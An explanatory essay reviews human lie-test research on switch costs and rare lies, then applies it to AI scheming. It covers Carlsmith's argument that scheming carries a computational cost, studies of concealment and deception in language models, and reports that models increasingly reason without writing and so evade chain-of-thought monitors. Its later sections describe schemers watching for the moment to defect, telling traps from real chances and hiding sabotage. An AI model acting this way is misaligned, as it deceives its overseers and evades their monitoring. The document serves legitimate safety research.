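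In the lie tests that varied how often people lied, the lowest share was one lie in every four answers. Any figure for rarer lies is an extrapolation from those tests.

### The truth proportion effect

In *The ease of lying*, Verschuere and colleagues changed the share of lies in a Sheffield lie test to see whether lying would become easier or harder. Their 63 students answered two sets of 36 questions about their day. They answered each question in the first set once truthfully and once with a lie, and the experimenters analysed only these answers. The second set varied the overall share of lies. One group always lied on it, bringing their share of lies to 75 per cent, another always told the truth (25 per cent), and a control group did each half of the time (50 per cent).

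The table shows the lie effect as a standardised difference, d.

| Share of lies | Lie effect in reaction time (d) | Lie effect in errors (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.36 | −0.32 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| 25% | 2.57 | 1.65 |

The lie effect grows when most answers are truthful and shrinks when most are lies, which is called the truth proportion effect. Frequent truth telling made a bigger difference to reaction times than frequent lying did. Students who mostly told the truth had a significantly larger lie effect than the control group, but those who mostly lied did not have a significantly smaller one. The frequent liars made slightly more errors on truths than on lies, though this could be chance (p = .09).

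Verschuere and colleagues conclude that frequent lying weakens the dominance of the truth and frequent truth telling strengthens it. They suggest that examiners could use this to detect lies by surrounding an incriminating question with statements the suspect doesn't dispute. For example, a suspect who admits being in Central Park at ten in the evening could answer questions about that truthfully, which should slow a false denial of the assault there.

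### How much of the effect comes from switching?

The students' readiness to lie may not have changed as much as these results suggest, because the share of lies also determines which answers are switches. The formula given earlier describes how this changes the lie effect when the order is random. With *p* as the share of lies, *L* as the lie effect on repetition trials, and *c*<sub>L</sub> and *c*<sub>T</sub> as the costs of changing to a lie and to the truth,

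measured lie effect = *L* + (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>L</sub> − *p* *c*<sub>T</sub>.

In the 2012 training study by Van Bockstaele and colleagues, the groups that lied 75, 50 and 25 per cent of the time during training had lie effects of 53, 145 and 239 ms on the balanced questions. If changing costs the same time *c* in both directions, then

53 = *L* − 0.5*c*

145 = *L*

239 = *L* + 0.5*c*.

The first and last equations give *L* = 146 ms and *c* = 186 ms. The formula then predicts a lie effect of 146 ms for the middle group, 1 ms from the observed value.

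This match is weaker evidence for switching than it looks. The three shares of lies are evenly spaced, so any explanation in which the lie effect changes linearly with the share of lies would put the middle group halfway between the other two. The match also does not show that the two switch costs are equal. If they differ, the data still give their sum, 372 ms, but not the size of each.

The match is also partly luck. The groups were small, and the lie effects varied widely within them, with standard deviations of 245 ms at 75 per cent lies, 123 ms at 50 per cent and 146 ms at 25 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for *c* therefore runs from about 30 to 340 ms.

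One in five trials was a catch trial, and an answer that follows one is not clearly a switch or a repetition. If catch trials removed the delay, only four fifths of the answers would carry a switch cost, and *c* would have to be about 230 ms to produce the same lie effects. Even 186 ms is well above the average switch costs of 25 and 78 ms in the Cardiff colour experiments, although people also answered much faster there. Something besides switching may therefore contribute to the truth proportion effect.

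One candidate explanation is goal neglect, in which people know a task goal but let it lapse, so they respond slowly or wrongly. In the standard example, which uses the Stroop task, De Jong and colleagues found in 1999 that people had more trouble ignoring the meaning of colour words when there were long pauses between trials. They attributed this to attention lapsing during the pauses. People may likewise neglect whichever goal they need less often, lying or telling the truth. Goal neglect therefore predicts the same order of lie effects as switching does.

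Another possible explanation is the oddball effect, in which people respond slowly to any rare type of stimulus. To separate this from switching, Van Bockstaele and colleagues suggest comparing a lie that follows four truths in a row with a lie that follows two, while keeping the number of lies in the sequence the same. Both lies are switches, so an ordinary switch cost would slow them equally, but the oddball effect would slow the first more.

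### Giving every group the same switches

In 2015, Van Bockstaele and colleagues tested the role of switching directly. The 121 students in their first analysis answered questions such as "Do you live in the Netherlands?" in runs of ten. In every second run, lies and truths alternated, so every answer was a switch. The runs in between contained only lies for one group, only truths for another, and a mixture for the control group. The experimenters analysed only the alternating runs and left out the first answer of each.

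When every answer is a switch, the formula reduces to *L* + *c*<sub>L</sub> − *c*<sub>T</sub>, whatever the share of lies. So if unequal switching alone caused the truth proportion effect, the three groups should have had the same lie effect. The table gives the results, with differences calculated before rounding. The control group lied slightly more than half the time because of a programming error.

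| Share of lies | Lies | Truths | Lie effect | Errors on lies | Errors on truths | Lie effect in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,499 ms | 1,411 ms | 88 ms | 16.5% | 14.9% | 1.5 points |
| 52% | 1,520 ms | 1,426 ms | 95 ms | 17.6% | 13.7% | 3.9 points |
| 25% | 1,389 ms | 1,332 ms | 57 ms | 22.4% | 15.1% | 7.2 points |

The truth proportion effect disappeared in reaction times but remained in errors, where the lie effect was significantly larger in the students who mostly told the truth than in those who mostly lied (d = 0.63). Van Bockstaele and colleagues conclude that switching explains only part of the truth proportion effect.

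The reaction times are harder to interpret than this suggests. The students who mostly told the truth were the fastest group but made the most errors when they lied. They may have rushed their lies, making them less accurate rather than slower. If they had slowed down enough to lie as accurately as the others, a truth proportion effect might have shown up in their reaction times too.

Strict alternation is also predictable, so students who noticed the pattern could prepare for each change. Within these runs they also lied on every second question, which should have kept the goal of lying active. Both would weaken any influence of the overall share of lies. The experiment is good evidence that the effect on errors does not require unequal switching, but it does not show how much of the usual effect on reaction times comes from switching.

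### Announcing the lie

The second 2015 experiment tested whether the truth proportion effect comes from goal neglect, in which case a reminder of the goal should reduce it. The 68 students in the analysis answered 36 general-knowledge questions eight times each. Before half of the trials, the word LIE or TRUTH appeared for one second and correctly announced the task. Before the others, the students saw only a cross for one second and did not learn whether to lie until the question appeared.

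| Share of lies | Lie, not announced | Truth, not announced | Lie effect | Lie, announced | Truth, announced | Lie effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,607 ms | 1,590 ms | 16 ms | 1,598 ms | 1,432 ms | 166 ms |
| 50% | 1,705 ms | 1,508 ms | 197 ms | 1,587 ms | 1,426 ms | 161 ms |
| 25% | 1,578 ms | 1,267 ms | 311 ms | 1,399 ms | 1,272 ms | 126 ms |

Without the announcement, the lie effect ranged from 16 ms in the frequent liars to 311 ms in the students who rarely lied. With it, the groups no longer differed significantly. In the error rates, the lie effect rose from −0.4 to 9.5 percentage points from the frequent to the rare liars without the announcement, and only from 1.8 to 5.0 points with it, but the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

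The announcement mainly sped up whichever answer was rare. Students who mostly told the truth lied 179 ms faster after it, and students who mostly lied told the truth 158 ms faster. The speed of their more common answers hardly changed.

Van Bockstaele and colleagues attribute much of the truth proportion effect to goal neglect. But they point out a confound. The announcement gave students a second to prepare for the coming task, and preparation reduces switch costs. Rare answers are mostly switches, so better preparation would help them most, just as a reminder would.

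They consider this a minor problem because the truth proportion effect remained in their first experiment, where all groups had the same switches. However, it remained only in the errors, while the announcement in the second experiment clearly removed it only in the reaction times. Switching could explain the reaction times in both experiments, since the effect disappeared from them when every answer was a switch and again when people could prepare for the switches.

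The detailed figures are weak evidence that switching was not the only cause. If the order was random, three quarters of the rare answers and one quarter of the common ones would be switches. If the announcement also saved a fixed amount of time on every switch and none on repetitions, the common answers should have sped up by about 56 ms, a third as much as the rare ones. They sped up by about 2 ms. Ordinary switch costs also rarely vanish after a second of preparation, so some truth proportion effect should have remained. However, the groups were too small to rule out such an effect, because the results after an announcement are compatible with a residual switch cost of up to about 80 ms.

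Learning could also have contributed. In this experiment, the same questions served both to set the share of lies and to measure the lie effect. A student in the frequent-lie group therefore had to answer each question falsely three times out of four, and may have come to associate the question with the false answer. The 2011 study and the first 2015 experiment avoided this by using separate questions for the two purposes.

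Van Bockstaele and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with reminders that do not reveal the task. An earlier Stroop study used words such as "fast" and "quick", which may help people concentrate without telling them what to prepare for.

Another approach is to vary the pause between answers. Van Bockstaele and colleagues (2012) reason that a longer pause should reduce switch costs but worsen goal neglect. In *Lying and executive control*, Debey, Verschuere and Crombez (2012) compared pauses of 0.2 seconds with pauses of 5 to 8 seconds, and the lie effect was larger after the long pauses in both experiments. This supports the idea that people can lose track of the goal of lying within seconds, but measuring how much goal neglect adds to the truth proportion effect would require varying both the pause and the share of lies in the same experiment.

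### From one lie in four to one in a hundred

The delay on a single lie is different from the time a person loses on average by mixing lies with truths. To calculate the average, compare someone who sometimes lies with someone who answers the same questions truthfully and never expects to lie. Three things slow the first person down:

- Every answer carries the mixing cost, *M*, because the person has to be ready for either task.
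- A share *p* of the answers are lies, and each adds *L*.
- Some answers are switches. In random order, an answer is a change to a lie with probability *p*(1 − *p*), since it has to be a lie and the one before it a truth. Changes to the truth are equally common.

Adding these up gives

average extra time per answer = *M* + *pL* + *p*(1 − *p*)(*c*<sub>L</sub> + *c*<sub>T</sub>).

The next table uses the estimates from the 2012 training data, *L* = 146 ms and *c* = 186 ms in each direction, and omits *M* for now.

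| Share of lies | Share of switches | How much slower a lie is than a truth | Average extra time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 146 ms | 166 ms |
| 25% | 37.5% | 239 ms | 106 ms |
| 10% | 18% | 295 ms | 48 ms |
| 5% | 9.5% | 313 ms | 25 ms |
| 1% | 2% | 328 ms | 5 ms |

As lies become rarer, each one takes longer compared with a truth, but the average delay across all answers shrinks towards zero. Someone who lies once in a hundred answers loses about half a second per lie, roughly 330 ms on the lie itself and the rest on the truthful answer that follows. Spread over a hundred answers, that is 5 ms each, far too little to notice in average speed. An observer who knew which answer to look at would have a much better chance of noticing the delay, but single reaction times vary so much that one slow answer is weak evidence of a lie.

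The last three rows are extrapolations, and the figure of 328 ms is very uncertain. Even if the lie effect continues to rise in a straight line as lies become rarer than 25 per cent, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 190 to 465 ms. The same calculation with the unannounced trials from 2015 gives a delay of about 450 ms. If goal neglect causes part of the truth proportion effect, *c* includes that part and is not a pure switch cost. The predicted delay for a rare lie could still be right, because it depends only on the lie effect continuing to rise at the same rate.

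The time lost also depends on whether the lies are grouped together. Suppose a person tells ten lies in a hundred answers. If truthful answers separate all the lies, the person switches to lying ten times and back ten times, and loses about 5.2 seconds in total. If the ten lies come in a row, the person switches only once each way and loses about 1.8 seconds.

For lie detection, Van Bockstaele and colleagues recommend asking mostly questions that suspects will answer truthfully and increasing the number of switches between truth and lies. These two aims conflict. When questions come in random order, switches are most common if half of the answers are lies. But switching then slows truths as much as lies, if a switch to the truth adds as much time as a switch to a lie. To make lies stand out, an examiner needs each lie to follow a truth and most truths to follow another truth, which means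 few switches overall.

### Do rare switches cost more?

The table is based on the assumption that the switch cost is the same however rarely switches happen. Research on ordinary tasks suggests that the cost is larger when switches are rare. In a 2006 experiment by Monsell and Mizon, switches made up 25, 50 or 75 per cent of trials, and the switch cost was largest at 25 per cent and smallest at 75 per cent.

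Siqi-Liu and Egner (2020), in *Contextual Adaptation of Cognitive Flexibility is driven by Task- and Item-Level Learning*, repeated this with different stimuli. The 40 people in their analysis switched between judging a letter as a vowel or consonant and a digit as odd or even. Each task had two cue words, and the cue changed on every trial so that seeing the same cue twice could not speed up task repetitions. With the cue 190 ms before the letter and digit, the switch cost was 46 ms when 30 per cent of trials were switches, 24 ms at 50 per cent and 27 ms at 70 per cent. With the cue 840 ms before, the cost was between 17 and 20 ms at all three rates.

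About half of the increase at 30 per cent came from slower switches and half from faster repetitions. People who rarely have to change task therefore seem to settle into the current one, which speeds them up when the task repeats and slows them down when it changes. A second experiment used three tasks, so participants could not know which one they would have to switch to, and the switch cost was again larger when switches were rare. People therefore seem to adjust their readiness for change in general, not only for one particular task.

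Other studies also found larger switch costs when switches were less likely. In *Exploring "phasic" vs. "tonic" accounts of the effect of switch probability* (Strivens, Koch and Lavric, 2024), people heard a man and a woman speak numbers at the same time and judged the number spoken by one of them. The cost of switching between voices was larger when switches were unlikely. In *Well under control* (2022), with 272 participants, a change of task lowered accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when switches were rare and by 6.6 points when they were frequent. Swainson and colleagues found a switch cost of 130 ms in one experiment, compared with 44 and 53 ms in two similar ones, and suggest that this may be because switches were less likely in the first.

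In most of these experiments, people did both tasks about equally often and only the rate of switching varied. *Crossmodal Effects in Task Switching* (2021) comes closer to the case of rare lies, where one task is also rare. In one of its experiments, which paired sights and sounds with spoken and foot-pedal responses, people seldom switched and seldom did one of the tasks. The less natural pairings still produced higher switch costs than the natural ones. Interference between two tasks can therefore persist even when one of them is rare.

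If someone lies once in a hundred answers, only 2 per cent of answers are switches, far fewer than the 25 or 30 per cent in the experiments on switch rates. If switches this rare slowed answers by twice as much as the table assumes, a lie would take about 510 ms longer than a truth, but the average extra time per answer would rise only from 5 to 9 ms. A liar who expects the critical question might avoid the increase entirely, as Siqi-Liu and Egner's participants did when they had more time to prepare.

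### The cost of waiting for an occasion to lie

The mixing cost, *M*, could matter much more because it applies to every answer, including the truthful ones. If staying ready to lie added 20 ms to each answer, it would add two seconds over a hundred answers. If only one of those answers were a lie, the lie and the return to the truth would add just half a second. In the experiments on ordinary tasks described earlier, the mixing cost sometimes disappeared with practice and sometimes remained at 16 to 38 ms. But people in those experiments switched often, and someone who rarely lies may not need to keep the lying task set ready all the time.

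The closest evidence comes from research on prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as feeding the dog after getting home. In a typical experiment, people decide whether strings of letters are words, and also have to press a special key if they see a certain syllable, which seldom appears. The cost is how much the intention to watch for the syllable slows the main task.

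Researchers disagree about whether such a cost is unavoidable. A view associated with a 2003 paper by Smith holds that people can carry out the intention only if they devote some attention to watching for the occasion. Einstein and McDaniel (2005), in *Prospective Memory*, argue that an event can also bring the intention to mind without any watching. Einstein and colleagues proposed in the same year that there should be no cost under certain circumstances, but a later article, also titled *Prospective Memory*, reports that Smith and colleagues created those circumstances and still found one.

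The size of the cost seems to depend partly on whether the main task draws attention to the relevant cue. According to *Strategic monitoring improves prospective memory* (2023), a meta-analysis, people are commonly slower or less accurate when it does not, such as when they look for a syllable while judging whole words. People with higher costs also tend to detect more of the cues, which suggests that they lose time by watching for them.

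The same distinction may apply to lying. Someone who has decided to lie about where they were on Friday night hardly needs to watch for the question, because hearing it will bring the lie to mind. But someone who must avoid indirectly contradicting a false alibi has to check every question for consequences they would otherwise ignore, which could slow all of their truthful answers.

People can also limit their watching to times when a cue is likely to appear. In *Looking for cues over time* (2025), people detected more cues when they had information about how likely one was to appear soon. This information also increased the cost when the main task did not draw attention to the cues. A liar might stay on guard when the conversation approaches a dangerous subject and relax the rest of the time. *M* would then be high for a few answers and close to zero for most.

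The cost may not reflect watching. The meta-analysis *Toward a Better Understanding of Costs in Prospective Memory* (Anderson, Strube and McDaniel, 2019) discusses an alternative called delay theory, in which people deliberately answer a little more slowly so that the intention has time to come to mind before they respond. A person waiting to lie could do the same. *M* would then depend on how much they feared missing the moment, and someone willing to risk telling the truth by accident could answer at full speed.

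The lie tests give weak evidence that *M* falls when lies are rare. In the 2011 study and both 2015 experiments, the students who mostly told the truth were the fastest group. On unannounced trials in the second 2015 experiment, they took 1,267 ms to tell the truth, 241 ms less than the control group's 1,508 ms. The control group's truths were more often switches, but with the 295 ms switch cost that the formula gives for these trials, the extra switches would explain only about 74 ms of the gap. The rest may come from a lower mixing cost, or the groups may simply have differed in speed. None of the three experiments included people who only told the truth, so they cannot show whether *M* falls to zero or stays large enough to outweigh the 5 ms per answer from the lies themselves.

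## What follows for an AI system that is honest most of the time?

An AI system that rarely deceived people would resemble the person who lies once in a hundred answers. If deception affected its performance as it affects a person's, it would lose little speed or accuracy on average, but each deception would be slow or error-prone, and staying ready to deceive might slow every honest answer. Some AI safety researchers think such losses make lasting deception less likely to arise, because training favours systems that perform well and wasted effort lowers performance.

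### The argument that scheming is costly

A scheming AI system hides its real aims and feigns good behaviour so that it can pursue those aims later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the word for systems that do well in training specifically to gain power for themselves or other AIs afterwards. Carlsmith estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that common training methods would produce a schemer, if the system has coherent goals, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. One reason for comfort, according to Carlsmith, is that a schemer has to do reasoning that other systems can skip.

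A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term aim, and check whether the time has come to act on that aim. Some schemers might work against their developers while still under human control, for example by putting hidden flaws into code, and would have to conceal this too. Carlsmith compares them to spies on the Manhattan Project, who can pretend to be loyal and act exactly like loyal employees unless they also sabotage the project.

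For a schemer, checking for the right moment to defect is probably harder than deciding to do well in training. Developers may watch the system closely and set traps, such as false opportunities to escape. Carlsmith compares the system to someone wondering whether to steal in a surveillance state, where the police keep trying to trick people into crime and control much of what people hear. Checking too much makes the schemer worse at its assigned task, which training penalises, and waiting too long may help its developers improve their defences. The schemer could store the conclusion that it should do well in training, but it might have to repeat the check for the right moment many times.

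Carlsmith illustrates how much extra computation this takes with an imaginary model that has 1,000 layers and can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the model needs ten steps to decide that it should do well in training, and can't start on its task until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1 per cent of its computation. This figure does not include checking for an opportunity.

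Scheming might also have an advantage, because so many different goals would motivate it that training could settle on a simple one. Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal would save at most 0.0001 per cent of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs this saving. But nobody has established how much extra computation would offset a given saving in parameters during training.

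Carlsmith calls the estimate "very initial and hazy". It may not hold for models that do some of the reasoning in parallel with their task, pass information through the same layers repeatedly, or can store the decision in memory. His best guess is still that the extra reasoning puts schemers at a net disadvantage, but he adds that both effects "could easily be in the noise" compared with factors such as how much space a model has for written reasoning or when developers stop training.

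### Carry-over within and between conversations

A previous task can interfere with the next one in a language model, as it does in people, only if a trace of the last answer remains when the model begins the next answer.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through its layers, which score every possible next token. Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the state of a standard model with fixed parameters depends entirely on the text it has processed.

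Shkolnikov demonstrated this with a guessing game and two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten, because nothing in the text distinguished one run from another. When the text did state a secret choice, both models recovered it in all 160 cases.

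Carry-over can therefore occur within a conversation, where earlier answers remain part of the text, but not between separate conversations unless something, such as a file of notes, brings text from one into the other. Without such transferred text, a system's honest answers in a thousand earlier conversations do not interfere with a lie in the next one.

Training is a partial exception because it changes the system's parameters. A system that answers mostly honestly in training might become more inclined to honesty, much as people find lying harder when they have mostly been telling the truth. But developers could not measure this as a switch cost, because it would affect every later answer alike.

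Within a conversation, carry-over from a lie might be harder to remove in a language model than in a person. A person can wait for the effects to fade, but a pause doesn't change the text the model processes. The lie's influence can weaken only as new text follows it, and some of that text may reinforce it.

### Choosing a mode, watching for an occasion and keeping to the story

People can reuse their task set when they give the same kind of answer twice in a row, but a language model has to work out from the text, for every answer, whether the situation calls for honesty or deception. Earlier answers may make this easier, but the model still has to do it each time. The part of the switch cost that people incur only after a change would therefore apply to every answer a model gives.

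This standing overhead might be tiny. *ThinkSwitcher* (2025) describes a small added module that selects long or short reasoning for each question. The selection takes 6 to 13 million arithmetic operations and the answer takes 17 to 157 trillion, so the module adds less than a millionth to the computation. In *MixReasoning* (2025), a model switches between detailed and concise reasoning within one answer. After each switch, it has to reprocess the text it wrote in the other mode, which takes about as long as writing one or two more tokens.

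Both systems choose a style of reasoning, and neither involves lying. A schemer has to make a harder judgment about whether it could get away with a deception. The results suggest that switching can take little effort once a system knows which mode it needs, and that most of the effort would go into working that out.

How much work a model must do to recognise an opportunity to deceive depends on how obvious the opportunity is. In the research on prospective memory, people lost less time when their main task already drew attention to the cue they were waiting for. A language model already processes the whole text, so it might recognise an obvious opportunity with almost no extra computation. If it had to tell a real opportunity from a trap, it would need to compare details irrelevant to its assigned task.

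A lie also affects later answers. Shkolnikov used the models' random selection to pick an option in the guessing game and left that choice in the text, and the models stuck to it in about 99 per cent of cases. Repeating a lie from earlier in a conversation should therefore be easy, but keeping everything else consistent with it is more work. In Carlsmith's example, an innocent murder suspect can just remember what they did that night, while the murderer has to invent details that fit together. A lying model would have the same difficulty in a long conversation, and in a new one it wouldn't even have a record of the lie.

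### What happens when a conversation changes task

Experiments on ordinary tasks show that earlier parts of a conversation can interfere with later ones. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave four models a conversation about one task and then a question from another, using five datasets and 15 combinations of tasks. The earlier questions came with correct answers, so the models' own mistakes on them could not affect the result.

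After six examples of summarising news, accuracy on algebra questions fell by about 8 per cent in GPT-4, 10 per cent in GPT-3.5, 19 per cent in Llama 2 and 23 per cent in Mistral, relative to their scores with no earlier conversation. But after six examples of judging whether film reviews were positive, Mistral's accuracy on algebra rose by 12 per cent. When the models switched to judging film reviews, the changes in accuracy ranged from a fall of 5 per cent to a rise of 3 per cent. The effect therefore depended on the model and the pair of tasks, and many of the estimates had wide margins of error.

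These figures are not switch costs, because Gupta and colleagues compared a conversation that changed task with no conversation at all, and any earlier text might have affected the models. They also measured how much the conversation reduced the probability of the answer a model would have given without it. In Llama 2, this reduction was largest when the earlier questions were also about algebra and the task did not change, so the comparison picks up effects unrelated to switching.

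Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, came closer to the human experiments by comparing two conversations of the same length. In one, the earlier examples came from the same task as the final question. In the other, they came from a different task. If *E* is the model's score on the final question, then

switch cost (%) = 100 × (*E*<sub>different task</sub> − *E*<sub>same task</sub>) / *E*<sub>same task</sub>,

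so a negative number means that the change of task lowered the score. They tested four models on six tasks, three with text alone and three with images. The table shows the average change in score when the conversation moved between the two kinds of task.

| Model | Text to image, 1 example | Text to image, 5 examples | Image to text, 1 example | Image to text, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.7% | −35.5% | +0.9% | −4.5% |
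| Gemma-3n | −18.9% | −42.7% | −2.1% | −7.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | −19.8% | −29.0% | +0.9% | −0.8% |
| Pixtral | −12.9% | −19.0% | +0.6% | −3.2% |

The drop grew with the number of earlier examples, as expected if the text of those examples causes the interference. If it does, an AI system might make more errors when it lies after a long run of honest answers in the same conversation.

Part of the gap also arises because examples from the same task show a model what a good answer looks like. For example, image captions are scored by how closely they resemble captions written by people, so seeing a few of those captions should raise a model's score. The formula includes the loss of this help in the switch cost. Since more examples give more help, the gap's growth from one example to five may partly reflect better performance without a switch.

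Switching between truth and lies is also a smaller change than switching from text to images, because the question, the topic and the form of the answer can all stay the same. When both tasks used the same kind of input, the models' scores still fell by 3 to 22 per cent after five examples. But a change in the amount of reasoning required did not significantly add to the loss in any model. These results leave open whether switching from honesty to deception would reduce a model's performance.

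People usually have more trouble switching back to their dominant task than switching away from it. The models showed the reverse pattern. Text is presumably the dominant material for a language model, yet the models' performance dropped little when they returned to it. If honesty is a model's dominant mode, this would suggest that starting to lie is harder than stopping. The analogy is loose, however, because images and text differ in many ways besides familiarity.

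*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the effect of a task change from what it calls attentional residue, in which irrelevant material early in a prompt affects how a model processes the rest, even if the task never changes. A lie could affect later answers on other subjects in the same way.

A change can also show up as lower confidence. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026), models listed words and sometimes moved from one group of related words to another. Every model gave the word that started a new group a lower probability than words within a group. This may reflect a wider choice of words rather than difficulty in changing. After "lion" and "tiger", several other cats are likely to follow, but once the list moves on from cats, the next word could be almost anything, so each possible word is less probable.

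### Are a model's deceptive answers less stable?

People tend to be less honest when they have time to deliberate than when they must answer quickly. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) found the opposite in language models. The models were given dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option, such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a colleague's work. Choosing the honest option meant losing something, such as a pay rise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models either answered at once or wrote out their reasoning first, sometimes in a set length of 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

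The models chose the honest option about 80 per cent of the time when they answered immediately. They were more honest when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased their honesty further. In one larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning helped but its length made almost no difference.

Models also changed deceptive answers to honest ones more often than the reverse when Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemma, had the models write new reasoning, or added random noise to their internal activity. The researchers infer that deceptive answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of a model's internal space.

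Some of this asymmetry would appear just because deceptive answers are rare, even if they had no special weakness. Suppose a model had an 80 per cent chance of answering any dilemma honestly on each attempt. On a second attempt, it would change 80 per cent of its deceptive answers and only 20 per cent of its honest ones.

Two further tests are less open to this objection. In the first, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each sentence and checked which answer the model favoured. In half the cases, reasoning had changed an honest answer to a deceptive one, and in the other half it had done the reverse. The model still favoured deception for shorter stretches than honesty, and it took longer to settle on a deceptive answer than on an honest one.

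In the second, they took two different pieces of reasoning that led to the same kind of answer, recorded the model's internal state just before each answer, and gradually blended one state into the other. Gemma 3 12B's answer stayed the same along all 192 paths between honest states, but along only 161 of 192 paths between deceptive ones. Qwen 3 4B's answer stayed the same on every path until the researchers added noise. The instability is therefore real in some models but may not be general.

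If a schemer's answers behaved in the same way, then the longer it considered whether to deceive, the more likely it would be to end up being honest. But the models in this experiment had no hidden aim. They weighed up an unfamiliar dilemma and recommended one of two options. A system whose training had produced a settled deceptive aim might hold to it much more firmly. The experiment also presented each dilemma separately, so it did not measure switching between honest and deceptive answers.

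Random selection also causes errors, because a model often picks its next token by chance, with higher-scored tokens more likely to be picked. Shkolnikov showed models a log and asked a yes/no question about it. In most cases the sampling settings ruled out the false answer. Where they did not, about one answer in five was false, even though the models could score the true answer higher. Similarly, a model that scored a lie higher could tell the truth by chance.

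Shkolnikov also found evidence that models respond to the chance of misleading someone. In a simulated trading firm, a model had traded on a secret tip and then had to report to a manager. If the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. Depending on how the question was worded, the difference ranged from 8 to 59 points in Gemma and from 1 to 25 points in Qwen. Still, both models' preference depended on what the manager knew, which is part of what a scheming model would have to check.

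Giving the models a reason to hide the source of the trade did not make them conceal it as much as they could. When the prompt also told them how to hide it, the preference for concealment was 48 points higher in Gemma and 24 points higher in Qwen. A large gap remained when the models could reason before answering. Perhaps they often fail to work out a deceptive strategy, as the cost argument would suggest, but they may also have been unwilling to deceive without an explicit instruction.

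### What a rare deceiver would pay

As with people, when an AI system lies less often, the lies themselves add less to its average effort per answer, but staying ready to lie adds as much as before. Suppose that checking for an occasion to lie takes 0.1 per cent of the computation in every answer, and that a lie takes twice as much computation as an honest answer. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, the lies and the checking each add 0.1 per cent to the total. If one answer in a million is a lie, the lies add only 0.0001 per cent, and the checking adds a thousand times as much.

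The cost argument against scheming therefore depends mainly on the standing cost of checking for an opportunity, which would take up some of a schemer's capacity on every task. Training can penalise only costs that arise during training, and a schemer that waits for its opportunity would tell few difficult lies before then. It might have to lie when asked about its aims, but these questions are similar enough that it could learn fixed answers, as people can when they lie about a few fixed topics.

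Even this pressure may be weak. A model would hardly need to check for an opportunity to deceive if the sign of one were unmistakable. A more capable model could also check with less effort. Carlsmith notes that deception often succeeds among people, and is easy for an adult playing against children or a poker professional playing against an amateur. Checking may then take the most effort for systems that are about as capable as the people and programs watching them.

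An AI system that lies once in a million answers can be slow when it lies, and mistakes in those lies have a negligible effect on its average error rate. But a single mistake could expose it, if the lie is inconsistent or the system lets the truth slip. Carlsmith expects that catching a real schemer in the act would greatly help safety research.

### Would anyone see the cost?

Reaction times show the switching cost in people but may show little in a language model. A standard model passes each token through every layer, so a difficult token takes about as long as an easy one. If the model uses some layers to decide whether to lie, the answer need not arrive later, but it could be worse because those layers have less capacity left for the task. If they had capacity to spare, the extra work could have no visible effect.

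A model does take longer if it writes out more reasoning before it answers. Carlsmith suggests that developers could make scheming harder by putting models under time pressure and making them plan in writing that people can read. A model would then have to either write out the extra reasoning that scheming requires or do without it.

Recent models depend less on written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee such models are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues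 (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the tests, add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down could probably also do some reasoning about whether to deceive. But unlike a mathematics problem, which contains everything needed to solve it, that decision would require the model to judge from incomplete information whether an opportunity to deceive was a trap.

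The trend seems to be tied to general progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing when they have lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, and that some design changes have the same effect. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link with perplexity. The post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a model that passes information through the same layers more than once. Such a model can do more steps per token, so the ten steps in Carlsmith's example would be a smaller share of its work.

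Even when a model writes out its reasoning, a reader may not be able to predict that it will deceive. Yuan and colleagues cut off Gemma 3 27B's reasoning before it revealed the decision, then had another model predict the answer from what remained. The predictions were right for about 97 per cent of the honest answers but only 53 per cent of the deceptive ones, barely better than chance. The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons, whichever option the model then chose. A second test cut the reasoning after 1,000 words, which sometimes left the answer visible. In that test, the predictions were right for 70 to 81 per cent of the deceptive answers from three models.

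Developers may be able to counter part of the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that makes written reasoning more informative about what a model will do. The method restored much of the lost information in models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and in ordinary models it improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. The predictions improved both for programs that read the written reasoning and for probes, which look for signs of a behaviour in a model's internal activity. Probes could matter most for detecting a model that rarely deceives, since it has to check internally whether a situation calls for deception, even if the check causes no delay and doesn't appear in the written reasoning.
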